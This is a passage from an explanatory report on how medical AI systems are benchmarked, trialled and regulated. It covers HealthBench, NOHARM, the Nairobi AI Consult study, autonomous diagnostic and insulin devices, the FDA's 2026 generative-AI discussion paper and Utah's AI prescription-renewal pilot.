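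*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points for each item by hand, without a clear reason for ranking one item above another or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. This should make marking more consistent, but guidelines often contain little about patients with four illnesses, and these may be the patients doctors are most likely to seek advice about.

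OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives the scores from its launch in April 2026.

| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
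| Physicians, with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI wrote this test, and its own product scored highest on it. About a third of the cases came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the test deliberately over-represents the hardest conversations, so a score of 59 does not mean that 41% of everyday answers are wrong. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication, completeness and appropriate escalation among the qualities its rubrics assess. The total does not show which of these lowered the physicians' score, so it does not show that their advice was more dangerous.

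The hardest questions are still difficult for more recent models. In June 2026, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard*, a score tracker, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first of only three models, with a length-adjusted score of 33.1 on a difficult subset of the original HealthBench.

### NOHARM: rating the harm in each recommendation

A safety test has to separate harm from these other qualities. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built one from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They rewrote 100 cases so that nobody could identify the patients. They then made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice, which gave 1,100 tasks in 10 specialties.

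For each case, Wu and colleagues collected actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means that the patient should receive the action, and that omitting it could do mild, moderate or severe harm respectively. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means that the patient should not receive the action, and that recommending it could do mild, moderate or severe harm respectively. Recommending or omitting an action rated 4 to 6 does not count as an error. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three physicians did.

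With a fixed list of actions, two familiar fractions become usable again. Precision (positive predictive value) is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall (sensitivity) is the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. The main score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a model recommends three of the six actions a patient needs and no others, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 67%. Wu and colleagues also gave more weight to errors that could do more harm.

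One study compared 20 language models with four clinical tools that search medical literature or guidelines before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. All the systems did worse on variants of the cases that changed irrelevant details.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. It makes no errors of commission, yet it could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. All the real systems did better, but this is a weak comparison because patients whose doctors don't use AI still receive their doctors' advice.

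In a randomised study, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, but still below the leading models alone. Chat transcripts showed that GPT-5.4 had often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians then left out of their plans. This differs from the experiments on automation bias, in which doctors accepted too much bad advice.

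The scoring may overstate omissions, however. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might leave out of a written plan because she would cover them in conversation. The cases came from outpatient care, so the rates may not apply to patients in intensive care.

Companies already use the results in their marketing. AMBOSS, which sells a clinical AI tool, says its product ranked first. Mullie (2026), Doximity's head of medical AI, makes a similar claim for Doximity in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe error rates among the four clinical tools, so a hospital should not choose between them on this basis.

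### Unsafe steps on the way to the right diagnosis

NOHARM tests a model's advice once per case, with all the information supplied. In hospital, a patient's results arrive over several days, and clinicians have to decide what to do before the diagnosis is clear. A system that names the right disease on day four may have recommended sending the patient home on day two.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors by replaying 300 cases one stage at a time. The cases comprised 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from the American hospital-records database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT collection. At each stage, the system received only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, and had to recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. At the last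 stage, it also gave a final diagnosis.

The researchers gave each decision separate ratings for clinical validity and potential harm, because an unjustified blood test can be poor practice without being dangerous. Harm scores ranged from 0 (none) to 3 (severe, such as a credible risk of death or permanent disability). They called a decision potentially unsafe if it scored 2 (a credible risk of clinically significant harm) or higher.

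A language model judged all 1,289 runs through the cases. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds then rated each of the 1,372 decisions in a sample of 300 runs, without seeing the judging model's verdict. Senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The rates below are based on the clinicians' ratings, weighted to represent all the runs.

| Cases | Correct final diagnoses reached through a potentially unsafe decision | Correct final diagnoses reached through a clinically unacceptable decision |
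|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% |

The sample was fairly small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 42.9% to 66.9%. The rows are also not directly comparable, because the strongest models ran only on the Chinese records, as data rules prevented sending MIMIC-IV to outside services. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs at the Chinese hospital, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

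The percentages are high partly because each patient needs several decisions. If each decision had an independent 25% chance of being unsafe, 68% of patients who needed four decisions would receive at least one unsafe decision (1 − 0.75^4). To check whether the number of decisions explained the result, Chen and colleagues counted only the first two decisions after admission at the Chinese hospital. Of the runs with a correct diagnosis, 40.5% still included an unsafe decision.

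Omissions were also the most common failure at the Chinese hospital, where physicians classed 42.0% of failures as time-critical actions that the system left out and 15.0% as settling on a diagnosis too early. An example of an omission would be failing to recommend an anti-clotting drug on the first day for a patient who needs one. The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the last stage before discharge.

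No patient received this advice, so these rates measure potential harm, not actual injury. The raters knew each patient's documented diagnosis, and this hindsight may have influenced them even though Chen and colleagues told them to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. If a system requested a test that the hospital had never done, it received no result, which may have made its later decisions worse.

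The researchers then tested what happens when someone objects. They took 150 first errors, gave the system different kinds of feedback and followed its next two decisions.

| Feedback | Original error gone at the next decision | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

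Rejecting the advice without saying why worked no better than saying nothing, so giving doctors only a "reject" button is unlikely to improve the system's next recommendation. Explaining the error usually fixed it, but new problems became more common. Chen and colleagues suspect that the system kept applying the correction after new results had made it out of date. Doctors who correct the system may therefore need to check whether its later recommendations still rely too heavily on the correction.

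### Kappa, and what counts as harm

Clinicians can check only a sample of a system's answers, so evaluators want language models to do the rest. To find out whether a model can replace a clinician, they measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because two people who each call 95% of decisions safe will agree about 90% of the time even if they decide at random.

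In Chen and colleagues' audit, kappa between the automated judge and the clinical reference standard was 0.54 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for whether a decision was unacceptable and 0.21 for whether it was potentially unsafe. The judge called 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, and the reference standard 23.5%. Agreement expected by chance is therefore

0.500 × 0.235 + 0.500 × 0.765 = 0.50,

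and a kappa of 0.21 means that they agreed on about 0.50 + 0.21 × 0.50 = 60.5% of decisions. Those figures are enough to fill in a table for 1,000 decisions.

| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| Judge: not unsafe | 65 | 435 | 500 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The clinicians agreed with only about a third of the judge's unsafe ratings, and the judge missed more than a quarter of the decisions they considered unsafe. A hospital could not correct these errors by halving the judge's count of unsafe decisions, because the judge and the clinicians often objected to different decisions.

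The clinicians did not agree well with each other either. On a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, the three annotators scored 0.63 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for validity and 0.23 for harm. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors. Their agreement was 0.16 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. One cardiologist may think a patient can safely wait until morning for a test, while another would want it done tonight. A rate of unsafe decisions therefore depends on the raters' standards, so a hospital should ask who the raters were.

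NOHARM's automated grader agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78), but it had an easier task than the judge in Chen and colleagues' audit. Physicians had already decided how harmful each action was, so the grader only had to recognise whether the answer contained it. The judge had written guidance on each disease but had to assess the harm in each decision itself. The comparison suggests letting software match answers to a rubric while clinicians decide what is dangerous. However, clinicians have to repeat that work for every new kind of case.

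### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the patient's record during a visit. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red warning interrupts the clinician until she acknowledges it, though she doesn't have to change her decision.

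Penda's staff used their knowledge of the clinics to shape the tool. They set missing vital signs to trigger a red warning, but relaxed the rules on incomplete histories because following every warning would have changed the clinicians' work too much. They added a green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the introduction of an AI decision support tool at 15 Penda Health clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. The analysis compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. These add up to 39,579 visits, although the paper's headline figure is 39,849. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without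 knowing which clinicians had used AI.

The table covers the main period, from March. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Approximate rate without AI | Approximate rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 35% | 31% |
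| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 57% | 49% |

The reductions are meaningful, but about half the visits with AI still had a treatment error. The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in documentation. This is most likely for history-taking, because the physicians could not tell whether a clinician had failed to ask a question or had asked it without recording it. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29.

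The tool had less effect at first. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in the group with AI ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as in the group who could not see the warnings. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed respected colleagues to coach others and showed clinicians how their use compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% in the group with AI and stayed at 40% in the other. Clinicians with AI also began to trigger fewer warnings, which suggests that they were learning from the tool. Their visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without AI.

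Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the group without AI, with one death in each group. In three of the cases without AI, including the death of a young adult with chest pain, the tool had produced red warnings that the clinician could not see. In three of the cases with AI, the tool had given advice that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had followed it. One of these patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red warnings did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

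In three other AI cases, including one involving a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. It could not have helped in the remaining three of the 12 cases, for instance because nobody had entered the necessary details. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new danger. That is reassuring, but 12 reports from nearly 40,000 visits are probably an undercount, because staff can report an injury only if they notice it and connect it with the visit.

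OpenAI had a clear interest in the result. It supplied the model, funded the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The study used random assignment, and the raters did not know who had used AI. Both offer some protection against bias, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

### Notes written by AI

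Clinicians also need to distinguish how often errors occur in notes from how much harm they can do. An AI scribe can invent something nobody said or leave out something important, and counting wrong sentences gives these errors the same weight as a clumsy phrase. Suppose a patient says that penicillin once made her throat swell. The next doctor will still understand this if the scribe words it badly, but if the scribe leaves it out, a doctor on the night shift may prescribe penicillin because the note doesn't mention the reaction.

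Even if an AI scribe made a mistake in only one sentence in 100, and the mistakes were independent, about a third of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.99^40). A hospital could have clinicians list the facts that must never be missing or wrong, such as allergies, doses and which side of the body needs surgery, and measure errors in those facts separately. Such errors can also cause other safeguards to fail. A tool like AI Consult, which checks the record for mistakes, might approve penicillin for an allergic patient because the allergy is missing from the record.

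### From a benchmark score to an injured patient

A benchmark measures only the first step towards an injury. For bad advice, a rough calculation is

injuries per case = share of unsafe advice × share that clinicians follow × share of those patients who are injured.

Suppose one system gives unsafe advice in 3% of cases, and the advice is so plausible that clinicians follow it 90% of the time. Another gives unsafe advice in 10% of cases, but it is so obviously unsafe that clinicians follow it only 20% of the time. Clinicians then act on unsafe advice in 2.7% of cases with the first system and 2.0% with the second, although the first looks far safer on a benchmark. For omissions, the same calculation uses the share that no clinician corrects in place of the share of unsafe advice that clinicians follow.

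A large share of a language model's harmful recommendations can reach the clinical record. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a model in African primary care, by Agweyu and others, including some of the Penda researchers. In that study, 67 of the 115 actively harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final record.

In the Nairobi study, the tool's measured benefit also grew without a change of model. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards, although GPT-4o's benchmark scores were the same in February and March. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of the difference may be chance, and Penda was also improving the tool's instructions and speed.

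Fewer errors do not guarantee healthier patients. In the Nairobi study, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call eight days after their visit said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer. A trial would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, even before allowing for differences between clinicians. The Nairobi study had fewer than 8,000 patients in each group. Patients' own reactions can also mislead. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

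## What must be shown before a medical system acts without a clinician?

A clinician in Nairobi could ignore AI Consult's red warnings, but when a system acts alone, nobody can catch its mistakes before they affect the patient. Its developers therefore have to show beforehand which patients it can handle, when it must stop, and that somebody can take over when it does.

In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper describes a way to compare the risks of different systems and a plan for testing them that resembles how doctors are assessed. It is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change in policy.

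### Two scales of risk

The first scale measures how independently the software acts. From least to most independent, the software can give information without directing anyone, give advice that directs someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The second scale measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, gives some of the agency's examples. A cardiovascular risk score does not direct anyone to act. A system that only advises people with chest pain on whether to go to hospital still carries a high risk. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one.

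Advice stays at the same level on the scale even if the software adds "talk to your doctor." A chatbot can also move up the scale during a conversation, starting with general facts about insulin and ending by telling the patient to change her dose. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether the output is reliable.

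Four real systems might go on the two scales as follows. The placements are judgements, and the first three systems do not use generative AI.

| System | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye diagnosis | Directs action, but no clinician checks the result | Moderate to severe, because late treatment can cost a patient her sight |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Fully autonomous between meals | Severe, because very low blood sugar can kill |
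| Chest X-ray sign-off | Fully autonomous for films it calls normal | Severe if it misses a cancer or a collapsed lung |
| Utah prescription renewals | Supervised at first, autonomous later | Limited to severe, depending on the drug |

The eye system is hard to place. In practice, the software makes the decision when it returns "no serious disease", because the clinic cannot check that answer and the patient goes home for a year. Nominally, though, it only gives advice, which would put it at the second level.

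The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two scales but told the FDA that the line between informing and directing is not obvious. It asked for worked examples and warned that companies will design around the categories if a small change in how they describe a product brings much stricter requirements. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not say how much evidence each part of the grid requires.

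### Diabetic eye disease

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software then outputs an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no previous experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. The reference standard was a specialist reading centre's grading of wider photographs and scans of the same eyes. By the FDA's count, 819 participants had results from both the software and the reading centre, and 198 of them had more than mild disease. The software found 173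 of these (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). Both rates were above their targets, which were 85% and 82.5%.

It also missed disease in 25 people, about 4% of everyone it cleared, who were told to come back in a year. This is tolerable mainly because diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly, so the next test may catch it in time. In pregnancy it can progress quickly, and the FDA says that pregnant women should not have this test. Patients with persistent blurred vision, floaters or earlier laser treatment should not have it either, because they need a specialist whatever the software finds.

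If a photograph is too poor to grade, staff take another, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If that fails, they refer the patient, which is sound because a cataract or bleeding inside the eye can blur the picture. In the trial, the software could eventually grade photographs from about 96% of participants. The Thai clinics followed a similar rule with less success, so a clinic should measure its own share of ungradable photographs before relying on the trial's figure.

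### Insulin pumps that set their own rate

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts an insulin pump to keep glucose in range. Most wearers still have to enter each meal into the system.

Sue Brown and colleagues published a randomised trial of one such system in 2019. For six months, 112 people used the closed loop and 56 used a pump and sensor without the automation. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and remained at 59% without it, a difference between the groups of about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using the closed loop developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin, after the tubing that delivers the insulin failed.

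The imaginary heparin program could exploit the six hours between blood tests, when nobody measured clotting. An insulin pump has much less opportunity to do this because it receives glucose readings every few minutes.

When the insulin pump in Brown's trial loses the sensor's signal, it returns to a background rate that the patient and her clinician have programmed. The wearer then takes over, but she may be asleep, so that rate has to be safe until an alarm wakes her. Designing this rule took clinical knowledge, because an engineer might have the pump switch off instead, and a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin can become seriously ill within hours.

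Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some blood cancers, also limits use of the system. It makes some glucose sensors read too high, and a pump acting on that reading would give too much insulin. The manufacturer therefore tells people taking the drug not to use the system with those sensors. As with the blood pressure sensor below the raised bed, the hazard is that the software responds correctly to a false reading.

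### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A radiologist reads any X-ray that ChestLink does not classify as normal with high confidence.

Louis Plesner and colleagues ran the software on past X-rays from 1,529 adults at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films (99.1%) and missed one of the 617 with a critical finding. It also flagged most of the normal films, clearing only 120 of 429. In use, it would have signed off 130 films, 8.5% of the total, and ten of those (7.7%) would have been abnormal. Both the 99.1% and the 7.7% reflect the same ten errors, but a hospital deciding whether to let the software sign off films needs to know what share of the signed-off films would be abnormal as well as what share of abnormal films it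 would catch.

The radiologists had originally reported an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal films. This comparison favours the software somewhat, because a radiologist may leave out an old scar that the patient's doctor already knows about. The share of wrong sign-offs would probably be lower in a clinic where most films are normal.

A smoker who is coughing up blood may need a CT scan even if his chest X-ray looks clear, and a radiologist who sees the reason for the request can recommend one. A hospital could therefore set the system's limits so that every request mentioning such symptoms goes to a radiologist.

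In the United States, two newer products draft preliminary chest X-ray reports for a physician to review. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA gave both Breakthrough Device designation in 2026, which is meant to speed up development and review but is not approval.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and answers questions about her health. The software checks for interactions and other dangers, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026) lists missing information, possible side effects and the need for a test as the main reasons for passing a request to a doctor.

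The scheme covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions, and only when a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The software cannot start a new drug or change the treatment.

Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah was still supervised when last reported, although news reports call it autonomous. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner authorises every request in the first of three phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the trial was still in that phase after seven months.

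Doctors will review the first 250 renewals in each drug category and a random 10% after that, according to Fortune (2026). Even if they find no errors in the first 250, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals.

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Of the requests it did not renew, doctors considered 69% rightly held back and the rest overly cautious. Overall, then, the first doctor agreed with the software in

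0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 85%

of cases. Doctronic had told Fortune that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

According to reports of the trial, at least one of two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise this figure. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had gathered, which makes it hard to notice a question it failed to ask. The state has started an independent review.

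By these figures, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor approved. A doctor can hold those 22 back if every renewal is reviewed, but doctors reviewing a 10% sample would see only about two of them. The 22 are not necessarily dangerous, because the first doctor had asked for more information, not declared the renewal wrong. After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incident, and the disagreements reported to it carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

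One of the founders said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but unless the system can distinguish overly cautious referrals from necessary ones, it would also renew some prescriptions that a doctor should have reviewed.

### What the software cannot see in a pharmacy record

Doctronic can work from a record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. A full medical record might also show that the patient has failing kidneys, is pregnant, or was taken off the drug by a hospital last week. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office accepts that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the scheme treats, but advises against requiring access to the full record. Most states already let pharmacists give emergency refills based on the dispensing history alone, and the patients who most need the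 service may have no regular doctor whose records the company could obtain.

The office also argues that the scheme has already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, where it proposes laboratory tests and doctor's visits for drugs still on the list.

| Drug | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove from the scheme |
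| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures, and pass any "yes" to a doctor; first fill of 30 days, doctor's visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every three months |
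| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These are testable safety requirements of the kind the AI Clinician lacked at first. They came late, in response to concerns from members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards. The medical board had called in April for the scheme's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live.

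Refusing or delaying a renewal can also harm a patient who runs out of tablets. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, but that figure covers every reason for missing doses, including cost and forgetting. Utah does not yet have robust evidence that the scheme helps, because it plans to measure most benefits in later phases.

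### Surgical robots

Surgeons grade the autonomy of robots from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). Shahid and colleagues cite a review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% only assist the surgeon's own movements. Three reached level 3, and none went higher. One robot removes prostate tissue by itself in living patients, but it follows a plan the surgeon draws up for each patient.

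Robots that learn their own movements have worked on models and animal tissue. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on videos of surgery had carried out the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs. Skills learned in simulation do not always transfer to physical robots. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies with results from both settings, in which the change in success rate from simulation to the physical robot ranged from a gain of 10 percentage points to a loss of 50.

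The condition for handing over control is especially difficult to write for surgery. A robot that stops halfway through cutting a blood vessel creates an emergency, so surgeons would have to identify the points in each operation where stopping is safe.

### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA's traditional method is to test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The agency doubts that this is practical for software that accepts any question. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the agency as noting that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach with two stages.

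The first is benchmarking, which resembles a written examination. Innolitics lists ten areas it might cover, including recognising an emergency, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when someone rewords the question. A system that carries out several steps would also have to pause for a person before doing anything irreversible. The test would apply to the finished product, not the language model inside it.

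Clinical confirmation comes second. The manufacturer would choose one or more of five methods, depending on the risk.

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The system processes real past cases |
| Shadow deployment | It runs on live cases, but its output stays hidden from those giving care |
| Standardised patients | It deals with trained actors |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases |
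| Prospective study | It affects the care of real patients under study conditions, sometimes in a randomised trial |

The cheaper testing methods show less as a system takes over more of the treatment. Old records contain answers only to the questions a doctor asked, so they are a poor test of which questions the software would ask. Shadow deployment, in which the software runs without affecting care, suits an X-ray reader because the image stays the same whatever the software concludes, but it suits an insulin pump poorly because each dose changes the patient's later glucose readings. If the software would have given two units at noon and the patient received four, her glucose at one o'clock is little evidence of what the software's dose would have done. A developer could use a simulator for early testing, but only a prospective study would show how the pump's own decisions affect the patient.

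A test also needs a pass mark. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes the agency's suggestion that developers could compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Half of all clinicians are better than the median, so a device that only matches it could be worse for patients who would otherwise have seen one of them, but much better for patients who would have seen nobody. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also says the right comparison depends on the intended use. The test may assess the clinician and device together for supervised software, and the device alone for an autonomous system.

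The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because studies before sale can bankrupt a small company. That cost is real, but the trade-off shifts the risk to the first patients. This is easier to justify for software that renews a prescription for skin cream than for software that sets an insulin dose.

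### Can a test show what a model will do untested?

An examiner who has watched a young doctor manage heart failure and a diabetic emergency will expect her to cope with a kidney problem that was not in the exam. That is reasonable because her abilities developed together. She learned how the heart, the kidneys and their drugs affect one another, and she treated patients under supervision for years. She also usually knows when to ask for help.

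A model can be good at one clinical task and bad at a related one, in ways that doctors rarely are. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested often reached the right diagnosis but made a potentially unsafe decision along the way. An examiner who tested only diagnosis would have been misled about treatment. Wu and colleagues found that language models did worse when irrelevant details changed. This is more troubling, because it suggests that a model that passes one case may fail a nearly identical one.

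Doctors also take unsafe steps on the way to a correct diagnosis, so a fair comparison would test doctors and models on the same cases. Models that do well on one medical test often do well on others, so a good score is some evidence about untested tasks, but it is weak evidence about the rare failures that matter most for safety. A model's blind spot can affect more patients than a single doctor's, because it is present in every hospital that uses the model.

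Testers can avoid part of the inference by drawing cases at random from the patients the system will treat. If 3,000 such cases produce no dangerous error, the true rate of such errors is probably below one in 1,000, whether or not the system has anything like competence. But a situation that arises once in 1,000 cases will appear only about three times in the sample, so testers have to find more examples, and clinicians have to tell them which rare situations are dangerous.

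Medicine also requires more than general competence. A hospital decides which operations each licensed surgeon may perform there, and a surgeon who is excellent at hernia repair cannot start operating on hearts without further training and supervision. In its comments, the Chamber similarly objects to broad claims of "competency" and wants tests of particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to involve a doctor, with a statement of where the system is unreliable. This approach seems safer for systems that act alone, but the list of tasks may be endless for a chatbot that will answer anything. That difficulty led the FDA to the analogy.

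The FDA cites proposals from several physicians and health policy researchers who support the competency approach. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the new terms add much, since device makers already have to verify and validate their products. More fundamentally, she argues that a pass mark should come from the device's requirements, and that the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for software whose output varies.

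A medical licence also allows a regulator to discipline a doctor or stop her practising. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), although the state can change the terms of the trial. The company told Fortune that its malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor. But its terms of service included a clause that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", which the Utah office has proposed removing.

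Comments on the FDA's paper closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with competing views on how to regulate these devices. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said that the agency aims to issue formal guidance on both generative AI in general and narrower topics. That may take a while, as the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that the key guidance followed years later.

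## Who has to argue that the system is safe, and what does the argument contain?

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers what a manufacturer should show a regulator. But a regulator cannot visit every ward, and some hospital software never comes before a device regulator. Someone still has to explain why a particular alert, used by particular staff on particular wards, poses an acceptable risk to patients. In England, the manufacturer and the hospital are each supposed to write that explanation, while American hospitals have more freedom and less guidance.

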